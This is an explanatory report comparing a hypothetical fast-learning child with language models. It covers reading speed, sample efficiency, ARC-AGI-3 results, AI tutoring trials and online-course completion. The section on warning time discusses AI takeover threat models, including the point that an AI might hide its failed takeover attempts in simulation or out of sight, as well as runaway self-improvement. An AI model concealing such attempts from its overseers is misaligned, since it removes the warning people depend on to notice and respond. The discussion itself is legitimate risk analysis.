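# Could a very fast learner with internet access skip formal education, and what would still limit it?

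## The fast-learning child and the AI that has read the internet

Whether a very fast learner could skip formal education is a thought experiment about how much practical ability reading can give. In its simplest form, a child with a computer and an internet connection immediately and permanently learns whatever it reads. Would this child need school, and what could it do after a week that it could not do before? It learns from the written record, meaning all the text, images, video, code and data that people have produced and a reader can reach online.

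Another version of the question replaces the child with an AI system trained on most of what people have written. This version is only partly hypothetical, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their abilities and limits are also evidence about the child's case.

How much the child learns in a week depends a good deal on how fast it reads, even if it understands and remembers everything at once. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary adult pace, it would read about 1.26 million words in seven twelve-hour days, or roughly a dozen long books. A child that read a thousand times faster would get through about twelve thousand.

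### Reading speed, sample efficiency and thinking speed

Reading speed is how much material a learner gets through in an hour. If two new employees receive the same 400-page manual on Monday, and one finishes it that evening and the other on Friday, they may know exactly the same things by the weekend.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or trial. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2026) compares a toddler, who may hear the word "book" thousands of times before saying it, with a preschooler, who may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The older child learns more from each hearing, without listening any faster.

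Thinking speed is the number of steps of reasoning a mind completes in a second. Two friends may both know how to split a restaurant bill, but one has the answer while the other is still adding up the starters. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) imagined a machine that does everything a person can do, 1,000 times as fast. He estimated that it could take a college course, homework included, in ten minutes, produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks, and read an average book in one second. The reading estimate is generous, because it implies that a person could finish the book in under seventeen minutes, and most people need hours.

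Hall tries to separate how fast a mind thinks from the limits of what it can learn at all. Thinking a thousand times faster is of little help to a mind that cannot grasp a subject, and it does not shorten the wait for a seed to sprout.

### How a language model learns

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word on average. After each token in a text, the model calculates how probable every possible next token is.

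In pretraining, a program feeds the model a very large body of text and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow. After each comparison, the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable next time.

In-context learning is a model's use of examples or instructions in the prompt. A model given the rules of an invented card game can often follow them for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change.

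In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or a verifier, which is an automatic check such as a test suite that runs code to see whether it works.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining, as part of post-training. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on that year's *International AI Safety Report*, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training. Developers still find it worthwhile to make models practise, even after training them on most of the written record.

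### Where the comparison with a child holds and where it fails

Children and language models are alike in one important respect, because both get most of their abilities from what other people have already worked out. *Limits to Learning*, an undated forum essay from the GPT-4 period, compares pretraining to the way each generation picks up language, counting and the rest of its culture by imitation. It claims that a person invents almost none of the things they do more cleverly than a chimpanzee. That may be an overstatement, but it explains why a machine trained on other people's text can do so much.

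The quantities, however, are very different. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on small language models, estimates that a child has encountered between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. Frank notes that developers routinely train even openly available models on trillions. The child above would need about fifteen thousand years to read one trillion words. So the language model has read far more than the child but, at least during pretraining, is much less sample-efficient.

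Frank's study suggests that the deficit relates to how learning changes over time. He modelled the vocabularies of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, using lists on which parents marked the words their child said. In the model, the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ (kappa). If every hearing of a word added the same amount, κ would equal 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. Frank then trained small models of an old design, GPT-2, on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, and their equivalent of κ stayed close to 1.

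This evidence comes from statistical fit, not from an experiment that changed how children learn, and it concerns only early vocabulary, a small part of what anyone learns. It also has little bearing on in-context learning, which, as Frank points out, typically emerges only after far more data than a child receives. A large model may therefore learn slowly in training but quickly in conversation, and it is not obvious which kind of learning should be compared with the child's.

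Other differences have nothing to do with the amount of text.

A child learns through its body by dropping things, burning its fingers and finding out how hard to push a door, while a model trained only on text has just descriptions of these events. Children also benefit from constant interaction with other people, which *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) contrasts with the text completion and artificial reward that shape a language model.

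A child also has to be willing to learn. A child with access to the whole internet may prefer cartoons, and putting pages about organic chemistry on the screen isn't enough to make the child learn it. Pretraining doesn't depend on willingness, because the developer chooses the text and the program processes all of it, including the tedious parts.

The child keeps adding to the same memory for decades. In *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, a 2024 *New Yorker* article, Joshua Rothman wrote of AI systems that it is "as though their minds freeze on graduation day". This describes a model's weights better than its behaviour, because a model can still use a document that somebody puts in its prompt. But unless somebody stores the new information or trains the model further, the next conversation starts without it.

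On the other hand, a developer can copy a trained model, so ten thousand copies can know anatomy after a single training run, while ten thousand children would each have to study it. Hall thought that anyone able to build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that emulates the scientific community, which keeps learning after individual members die. If he is right, it may be better to compare the AI with a whole university of fast-learning children than with one child.

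Those copies cost money to run, and researchers disagree about how the cost of an hour's work is changing. The philosopher Toby Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, is rising exponentially. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, contradicts this. It compares the cost of AI and human work on tasks of the length that each leading model completes half the time, and finds that the AI's relative cost has not risen from one model to the next.

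The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a trial of a harder kind of task by the research organisation METR. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that people need about 16 hours to make an already highly optimised program one percent faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models try, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. The models stopped being better value than people at spending levels between $0 and $3,300. One task cannot settle the dispute, but this one shows that AI with a low hourly cost on routine problems may still be an expensive way to make progress on difficult ones.

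### Turing's child machine and Valiant's educability

The idea of giving a machine something like a childhood is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own rate would need about fifty years to write the program directly. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed a "child machine", a fairly simple program that its makers would then educate. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

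Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He did not think its lack of a body would matter much. It would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. But he cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions. That condition is a problem for a child who only reads, because a web page cannot detect that its reader has misunderstood it.

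Turing also saw that rewards and punishments are a poor way to convey information. If a teacher uses nothing else, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing concluded that the machine needed another channel, such as a language in which to receive orders. Modern AI training is similarly divided between pretraining, which supplies a huge amount of information through text, and reinforcement learning, which then adds much less through scores.

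Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls the capacity that Turing wanted to exploit "educability". His *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus* defines it as a combination of ways of acquiring knowledge and the ability to apply that knowledge to particular situations. Learning from examples is one component, and current AI systems have shown how powerful it can be. Educability also includes taking in a system of beliefs that rests on other people's experience, and Valiant believes this broader capability distinguishes humans from other species. Rothman's account of Valiant's book stresses that a person may combine pieces of knowledge years after acquiring them, for a purpose nobody originally foresaw.

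Valiant warns that people are much better at absorbing information than at judging whether it is true, and that they can seldom check a report of something far away. This warning applies especially to a fast learner. A child who immediately learned everything they read would learn mistakes, frauds and out-of-date textbooks as quickly as accurate information, so they would also need a way to tell which information to trust.

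### Why the answer bears on warning time

For people who study catastrophic risk from AI, meaning mass deaths or worse, the question is largely about timing. If reading and thinking are enough for real capability, an AI could become dangerous very soon after it became highly intelligent. If it also needs slow steps, such as months of practice, experiments or buying equipment, people may have time to notice and respond. The answer would also affect which dangers come first, since a harm that requires only a computer involves fewer slow steps than one that requires a laboratory.

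An AI's reading adds little warning time. The child studies for a week after someone gives it the computer, whereas a language model finishes pretraining before anyone uses it. Any warning time has to come from the later steps.

*Limits to Learning* argues that these steps are unavoidable. An AI attempting something without precedent, such as taking over the world, would lack the necessary data and would have to gather it "by trying and conspicuously failing". The AI would plausibly have to try and fail, but the claim that it would fail conspicuously is harder to defend. It might make its failed attempts in a simulation or where nobody is looking, and then the delay would give no warning. Hall had a different worry, that a sped-up AI of exceptional intelligence might improve itself at an ever-increasing rate, whereas one of average human intelligence might just get a lot of work done. Kaj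 Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses research on human expertise to assess how easily a machine could acquire superhuman capability. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether thought can replace experiment.

Turning written knowledge into action takes several stages, and a learner may be fast at one and slow at the next. Suppose the child or the AI wants to make a better battery. It first reads what has been written about batteries. It must then learn the practical skills, including tacit knowledge, which experienced technicians use but have not put into words. From published results, it may deduce that an untried mixture of chemicals should last longer. To test this, it has to charge and discharge real cells until they wear out. All of this requires materials, a laboratory, money and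 the help of people who may have reasons to refuse.

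## How quickly written knowledge can be learned

No person could read everything that even a small language model learns from. Researchers trained the language model talkie only on a collection of English writing from before 1931. talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base* gives the collection's size as 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words. Reading nonstop at 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,480 years to finish it.

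A child who read a thousand times faster would finish the collection in about a year and a half. At one book a second, the speed Hall imagined, it would take a little over three weeks, assuming 100,000 words per book.

Current language models learn from trillions of words, and a developer can train a model on one trillion words in weeks or months. If that takes ninety days, the model processes the text about 30,000 times faster than a person could read it.

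Much of that speed comes from processing many passages at once. The developer spreads the text over thousands of chips, which together process a large batch before the program adjusts the model's weights. It is as if a thousand students each read one page of a textbook and then pooled their notes. The class would finish quickly, but the student with page 300 would read it without having read page 299, while a child who reads the pages in order can use each one to understand the next.

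### How much a learner gets from each word

Children also need far fewer words than language models do. *Once Upon a Time* estimates that a model trained on a trillion words has received 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as a 13-year-old.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tries to close this gap. Researchers train language models on as much text as a child might encounter, and the organisers compare the results. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the "Strict" track allows fewer than 100 million words and the "Strict-Small" track fewer than 10 million. The main benchmarks concern syntax. A test might check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table". Other tracks have added images, several languages, or a larger model that the small one can interact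 with.

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge want cheaper training methods and better models of how children learn. Some entrants borrowed ideas from the classroom. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) lists one entry that sorted sentences by difficulty and another that used grammar induction, in which a program works out grammatical structure from raw sentences.

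Grammar can be learned from relatively little text because almost every sentence contains an example of it. A child hears verbs agree with their subjects thousands of times a day. But the melting point of a particular solder may appear on only a few pages anywhere, and a learner given 100 million words that don't include those pages can't learn it, however clever the learner is. So even a model that learned grammar as efficiently as a child would have to read a great deal to know what an engineer or a pharmacist knows.

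More text keeps helping a language model, but by less and less. Researchers often describe this with a formula:

L(D) = E + B/D^b

D is the number of tokens in the training text, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. L is the average, over all tokens in that unseen text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited training text, since nobody can always predict what a writer will put next. B sets the size of the part of the loss that more text can remove, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks.

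Doubling D divides the removable part by 2^b. Suppose b is 0.3 and the removable part is 1. The first doubling reduces it to about 0.81, the second to 0.66 and the third to 0.54. The first doubling removes 0.19 and the third only 0.12, although the third requires four times as much new text. With this value of b, halving the removable part takes about ten times the data.

This pattern makes sense because the extra text mostly repeats what earlier text already covered. After reading one pancake recipe, a reader knows how to make pancakes and would learn little from the hundredth. However, the formula describes the effect of adding more text of the same general kind, so a developer can't use it to predict what a small amount of unusually good text would do. It also measures how well a model predicts text, and a small drop in average loss might include the difference between getting a chemical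 calculation right and getting it wrong.

Because of this repetition, a child who remembers everything after one reading could read one recipe, skip the other ninety-nine, and still know nearly everything in them.

### Learning a game without instructions

Training on text shows how much a model learns from trillions of words, but it is less informative about how quickly the finished model can learn something new. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests that speed with games the player has never seen.

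Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and the picture changes. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as keys or flowers so that a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that move on purpose. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

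The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the typical successful human tester finished a level in *h* actions and the AI took *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a limit on the bonus for beating the human. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores one percent. The score measures sample efficiency. Time spent thinking doesn't affect it, so a slow thinker who experiments sparingly can do very well.

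People are good at the games, but their results vary more than the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of them might suggest. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered keeping a game if at least two of them completed every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%.

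When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores that spring for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for OpenAI's September model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

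The two Astra results come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

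OpenAI had already shown with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that keeping a model's earlier work can greatly raise its score. ARC Prize's harness at the time deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

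OpenAI has an obvious interest in a more generous test, but François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted much of the company's argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this benchmark. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists even higher scores for the autumn, including 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These are single figures that don't separate the two harnesses, so they don't show progress from Astra's 62.7%. Not all models have this ability. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the previous benchmark in the series, which uses static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games.

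Astra finished the games, and with the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The strongest models tended to play about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the rules, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could win.

One reason for caution is that AI developers may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can generate many look-alike tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. The benchmark's developers believe that something like this had already affected the two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. To make such training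 less useful, the foundation keeps ARC-AGI-3's scored games private and makes them deliberately different from the public ones. That probably helps, but practice on thousands of vaguely similar games could still explain part of the improvement.

Language models need an enormous amount of text to become capable, but some can then learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical successful adult, who also brings decades of experience. It is now hard to argue that these models are simply inefficient learners. The games are small and predictable, though, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general human-level intelligence.

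The learning is also expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they completed.

### Why a deployed model does not keep what it learns

A person who spends an afternoon on one of these games will be better at it the next day, but a language model that learned the game in context has to learn it again in a new context, because its weights haven't changed.

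Developers could continue to adjust the weights while people use the model, but training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on Portuguese contract law for a week might become worse at arithmetic, and the developer would have to test everything again to find out. Many customers also share the same weights. If the model permanently learned from each conversation, it might reveal one customer's secrets to another, and a few users could deliberately teach it falsehoods.

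Continual learning research studies how a model can keep acquiring knowledge without losing what it had. One partial approach is test-time training, in which a program adjusts the model's weights using the examples in the task at hand. *ARC-AGI-3* credits this method with a breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the first set of puzzles. The winners of the 2025 competition combined it with artificially generated practice puzzles and got 24% on the harder second set, using a small model with 4 billion weights. These results show that a model can learn through its weights from very few examples. But a competition entry only has to improve at one kind of puzzle, so the results don't show that a model can also keep its other skills, as an employee must when learning a new accounting system.

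In practice, fast learning depends heavily on notes. When Astra played with the Standard harness, it invented a shorthand for recording where things were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. One of its notes listed which bars to lengthen or shorten, and in what order.

One model can also use notes written by another. The software company Agno tested a small Google model on ARC-AGI-3 games, and it scored 37. With notes from a stronger OpenAI model, it scored 96 and used about a third as many tokens per game. This was the company's own test on public games, and notes about one game may be useless in another. Still, the result suggests that some of what a model learns while working can outlast the conversation if somebody saves it as text.

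A night nurse who reads the day shift's notes depends on the day nurse having written down the right things. The notes may not mention that a patient seemed slightly confused at lunch, and by midnight that may be the most important fact about the patient. GPT-5.6 Sol had this difficulty when it could see its earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them. Condensing a long history helps, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later.

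### Whether learning can be instant

So far this report has assumed that the child learns each page immediately. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, disputes whether any mind could do this. It argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three frames of a falling apple.

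A learner can fail to reach a conclusion in two ways. The first is a lack of information. If someone tells you only that the oldest of their three siblings is a man and the next is a woman, you can't work out the sex of the third, however intelligent you are.

The second is a lack of time. A map and a list of cities determine the shortest route that visits all of them, and trying every possible route would find it. But with a couple of hundred cities, this would take longer than the age of the universe, even on computers millions of times more powerful than today's.

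The essay then claims that learning anything substantial takes a series of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. A child can't learn to raise numbers to a power before learning to multiply. A learner can skip a step only if it already has the result from a teacher, earlier study or the way its brain is built. An inborn talent for physics would also count as knowledge, and evolution or a designer would have had to put it there. The essay concludes that training a mind from nothing must be slow and use a lot of data.

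The ARC-AGI-3 results give this some support. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned by reinforcement which actions changed the picture, and explored as much as it could to find a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on the hidden games. Astra, which had an enormous amount of prior knowledge, needed far less exploration on a larger set of games. The author had also expected reinforcement learning to become easier once a model had learned broadly from text, and post-training has since become a major source of improvement.

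The word "slow" is much harder to defend. One reader of the essay pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. By the reader's account, it rediscovered about 400 years of chess theory in an afternoon. The author could reply, as he did when another reader asked about playing millions of games of Go, that this is a lot of processing. That is true, but the processing still took only an afternoon.

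The same reader accepted that there are limits to how fast anything can learn but suggested that they are far above human performance. Machine multiplication also has a speed limit, yet a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981, would beat all of humanity in a multiplication contest. To show that learning is different, the essay would need to estimate how many steps learning takes and how long each one lasts. The author admits that the number of steps might be quite small, that the route problem is only a loose analogy, and that he has no exact definition of "slow".

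Another objection is that a learner may need little built-in knowledge. Human DNA contains less than a gigabyte of information, which limits how much evolution can give a baby in this form. If such a small head start makes children so efficient at learning, engineers might find something comparable for machines. The author found this surprising and partly conceded the point. He argued that growing a human from DNA also contributes information, but nobody in the discussion could say how much.

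For a learner with internet access, the argument is weaker still, because other people have already taken most of the steps and written down the results. Newton had to invent much of his mathematics before he could explain the orbits of the planets, but a student today can learn both the mathematics and the explanation from textbooks. The child would still have to read the books in a sensible order, because a page of quantum mechanics would mean little before it had learned some algebra. But the extra books would take a fast reader little time. The order of steps matters much more when nobody has written down the next one.

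### What the written record lacks or gets wrong

A very fast reader would quickly reach the limits of the material. Some of these limits are trivial, such as scanning errors. When a machine converts an old newspaper into text, "the" may become "tbe" and two columns may run together. A person can usually guess the original wording. According to AI Beat (2026), the researchers who built talkie compared how quickly models learned from different parts of their collection and estimated that machine-scanned text required about three times as much computation for the same benefit.

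The written record is also uneven. *Introducing talkie*, the researchers' own account, notes that nearly all modern language models are trained on web text, either directly or through text that other models produced. Programmers write a great deal online about their work because they spend their days at computers and like answering each other's questions. People who run small abattoirs write much less about theirs. A learner who has read the whole web will therefore know some occupations very well but others mainly as an outsider would.

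Failed experiments are harder to find than successful ones. Suppose that twenty laboratories each test an additive that does nothing for batteries, and that each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one laboratory sees an improvement is 64%. If one does, it publishes a paper, while the others leave their results unpublished and try something else. The child then reads one careful report that the additive works. Reading a thousand times faster would not correct this mistake, because the other results are not available to read.

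A child who had also studied statistics would be suspicious of a single positive result but still wouldn't know about the other nineteen tests. It might have to repeat the experiment to find out what several laboratories already know.

Other information is written down, but not where the child can read it. Many scientific journals charge for access, and the child may have no way to pay. A battery manufacturer may have recorded exactly how long to dry each component and at what temperature, in documents that only its employees can open. Anyone with those documents could read the answer, which isn't true of unwritten know-how. Without them, the child would have to buy the information, persuade someone to share it, steal it or discover it independently.

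These gaps matter more in some fields than in others. A published mathematical proof usually contains most of what a reader needs to check it. In manufacturing, the details that make a product cheap and reliable are often those a company has the most reason to keep secret.

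## What school provides besides information

Most of what a school textbook contains is also online, so a fast learner could find it without school. But teachers also choose what pupils study and in what order, set and mark exercises, make sure pupils do the work, and bring them together with other people. The school or an examination board then certifies what each pupil has learned, which gives employers a way to check the knowledge of applicants they have never met.

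### Choosing the material and setting the pace

Beginners often don't know what they need to learn. A twelve-year-old who wants to design bridges may never have heard of statics, the study of forces on things that stay still, and so wouldn't think to search for it. This is fairly easy to fix, though, because universities publish their syllabuses and reading lists. The child could copy the list for a civil engineering degree in a few minutes. Choosing an unhelpful book also matters less to a fast reader, who loses very little time on it.

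In the forum discussion *Is school good or bad?*, one contributor complains that schools force pupils through subjects they will never use, and that teaching a whole class bores the quickest pupils and leaves the slowest behind. Another says they would never have become a mathematician without the "light coercion" of school. These are only personal recollections, but both could be right about different people. A child who could learn a whole subject in an afternoon would lose little if it later proved useless.

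The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth offers better evidence about pace. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and found many of its participants by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the mathematics part of the SAT, a test for American college applicants. In *When Less Is More* (2013), Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared 363 participants who had skipped a school year with 657 similar participants who had not. Those who skipped were more likely to earn advanced degrees and publish research in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and tended to do so earlier.

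These children weren't chosen at random to skip a year. Parents who ask a school to move their child up may also help in other ways, and matching children on test scores and background can't fully remove that difference. The children also stayed in formal education, and most went to university. Their success is a good reason to let quick pupils move faster, but it is weak evidence of how a child who never attends school would do.

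### How much practice people need

Pupils also learn by attempting exercises and finding out what they got wrong. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) measured how much of this practice students need. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 learners, from late elementary school to college, who used tutoring software, online courses and educational games.

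The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as multiplying before subtracting, and fitted a model to the students' answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A student who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. The starting level and learning rate depend on the student and the skill.

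Most students had already had a lecture or some reading, yet the typical student got only about 65% of first attempts right. Reaching 80%, which the researchers counted as mastery, took about seven attempts per skill. When the researchers ranked students by starting level, a student a quarter of the way up needed about 13 attempts, and one three quarters of the way up needed about 4. When they ranked students by learning rate instead, the numbers were 8 and 7.

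In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger concluded that people who start behind will progress as much as anyone else if they keep practising. If so, many people who seem to learn quickly have simply had more preparation.

But this method may miss much of what makes a learner fast. Skycak, a maths teacher who also works on learning software, points out in *Critique of Paper* that the starting level includes whatever a student learned from the first explanation. In his example, which uses numbers from the study, one student starts at 75% after the lecture and reaches 80% in three or four attempts, while another starts at 55% and needs 13. Their learning rates are about 0.08 and 0.09, so by this measure the student who needed 13 attempts learned slightly faster.

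Skycak also describes a gifted pupil who spent about a year preparing for an American college-level calculus examination through a weekly conversation and about 400 problems. The boy got the top mark of 5, while Skycak's class of five eighth-graders worked through about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6. This is one teacher's account of one boy, who had already spent three years discussing maths with him every weekend. But the gap in the number of problems is so large that those earlier discussions probably don't explain all of it.

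The similarity in learning rates also depends on which attempts the researchers count. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to 26 of the original 27 datasets. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated variation in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the variation in starting levels hardly changed. This may be partly because some tutoring software lets students move on once they have mastered a skill, so long records come disproportionately from struggling students. Improvement also tends to slow with practice, so a straight line fitted to a long record can hide rapid early progress.

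Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali also found the original pattern among more than 15,000 users of their company's maths software (*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*), and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports something similar for chemistry students at two-year colleges. However, Simpson and her colleagues used the same kind of model, so their larger sample doesn't answer the objection about which attempts to count.

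Most people clearly need to practise after reading, and it is uncertain how much less practice an exceptional learner would need. But even ordinary amounts of practice take less time than a school year suggests. Skycak's pupils did about 300 lessons of ten questions each, plus 300 reviews of three questions each to stop them forgetting. A child with a perfect memory could skip the reviews. If each of the remaining 3,000 questions took three minutes, the child would finish in 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and sooner if they needed fewer questions because they learned more from each one.

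### Human and AI tutors

A good tutor can ask a pupil to explain an answer and then correct a misunderstanding that a web page would not detect. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) combined the results of 96 randomised trials of tutoring by people. On average, tutoring raised test scores by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile.

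A fast learner with internet access could use an AI tutor instead. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students some material in class and other material at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the AI, and most spent less time. The researchers had written the AI's instructions carefully and given it worked solutions, and Harvard students are probably better than most at working alone.

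British schools tested an AI tutor under closer supervision. Eedi's *Launched* describes a seven-week trial that the education company ran with Google DeepMind, involving 165 pupils in five schools. The AI drafted messages for pupils who needed help with maths, and human tutors checked each draft before sending it, approving 74.4% without changes. The analysis gave a 93.6% probability that pupils with the supervised AI became better at applying what they had learned to new material than pupils with human tutors alone. Eedi calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions" and has started a larger trial. Because tutors checked every message, the results can't show how well the AI would have taught unsupervised.

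Using AI to get answers is different from using it to learn. Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school and gave some of them an ordinary chatbot for maths practice. These pupils solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam afterwards, when nobody had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. The child in the thought experiment would remember any solution it read, but might still struggle with a problem whose solution it hadn't seen.

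### Who finishes without a teacher

Universities have offered free online courses to anyone, and most people who sign up don't finish. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) examined every massive open online course that Harvard and MIT ran on the edX platform from 2012 to May 2018. The courses drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people, and about half of those who registered for a course never opened it.

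| Learners in 2017–18 | Share who completed the course |
|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 3.13% |
| Those who said they intended to finish | 15.42% |
| Those who paid for a verified certificate | 46.02% |

A low completion rate needn't mean that a course failed, since some people only want one lecture. EDUCAUSE Review (2014) proposed counting only those who enrolled intending to earn a certificate. But even among people who said they meant to finish, about five in six didn't. Those who paid finished much more often, though this may be mostly because people who were already determined were more likely to pay.

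Sending learners reminders or asking them to make a plan hasn't solved the problem of low completion rates in online courses. Harvard Gazette's *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (2020) reports on a large study of these inexpensive measures. Dustin Tingley, one of the researchers, said it showed how difficult it is to raise those rates.

Younger pupils may not even start. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American elementary school pupils. All were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others in small groups with a person who encouraged them but didn't teach reading.

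Only 60.7% of the pupils working alone in one district and 53.3% in the other ever used the AI tutor. Including those who never used it, pupils in these groups averaged about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The provider says pupils typically begin to benefit at thirty minutes a week. Adding a person raised average weekly use by about one minute in the first district and four in the second, but reading scores didn't improve. Pupils used the tutor so little that the trials provide almost no evidence of how well it teaches.

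The best-known claim that children can manage without teachers comes from Sugata Mitra, an Indian education researcher. In 1999, he put a computer in a wall between his company's office in New Delhi and a neighbouring slum, and left the slum's children to use it. *Hope in the Wall* (Arora, 2010) recounts that within eight months they could open programs, browse the web and download games and music. The children told the researchers that they had taught themselves. Mitra called the method "minimally invasive education", and his organisation installed similar computers elsewhere in India and abroad.

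Arora came across two abandoned sites in the Himalayas. Vandals had shut down the one in the town of Almora within months. The other, in the village of Hawalbagh, lasted about five years, until the authorities cut off its power over an unpaid electricity bill. Keeping it running would have cost about eight dollars a month. According to its caretaker, an instructor had guided the students full-time, so even this site hadn't relied on children alone.

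Arora acknowledges that two failed sites can't show that the idea fails everywhere. Her more serious criticism is that nearly all the evidence for Mitra's success came from his own organisation. Clark (2020), in *Mitra hole in wall but holes in research*, likewise finds little independent evidence and considers much of the learning low-level. Learning to download a song is useful, but it is much simpler than learning algebra.

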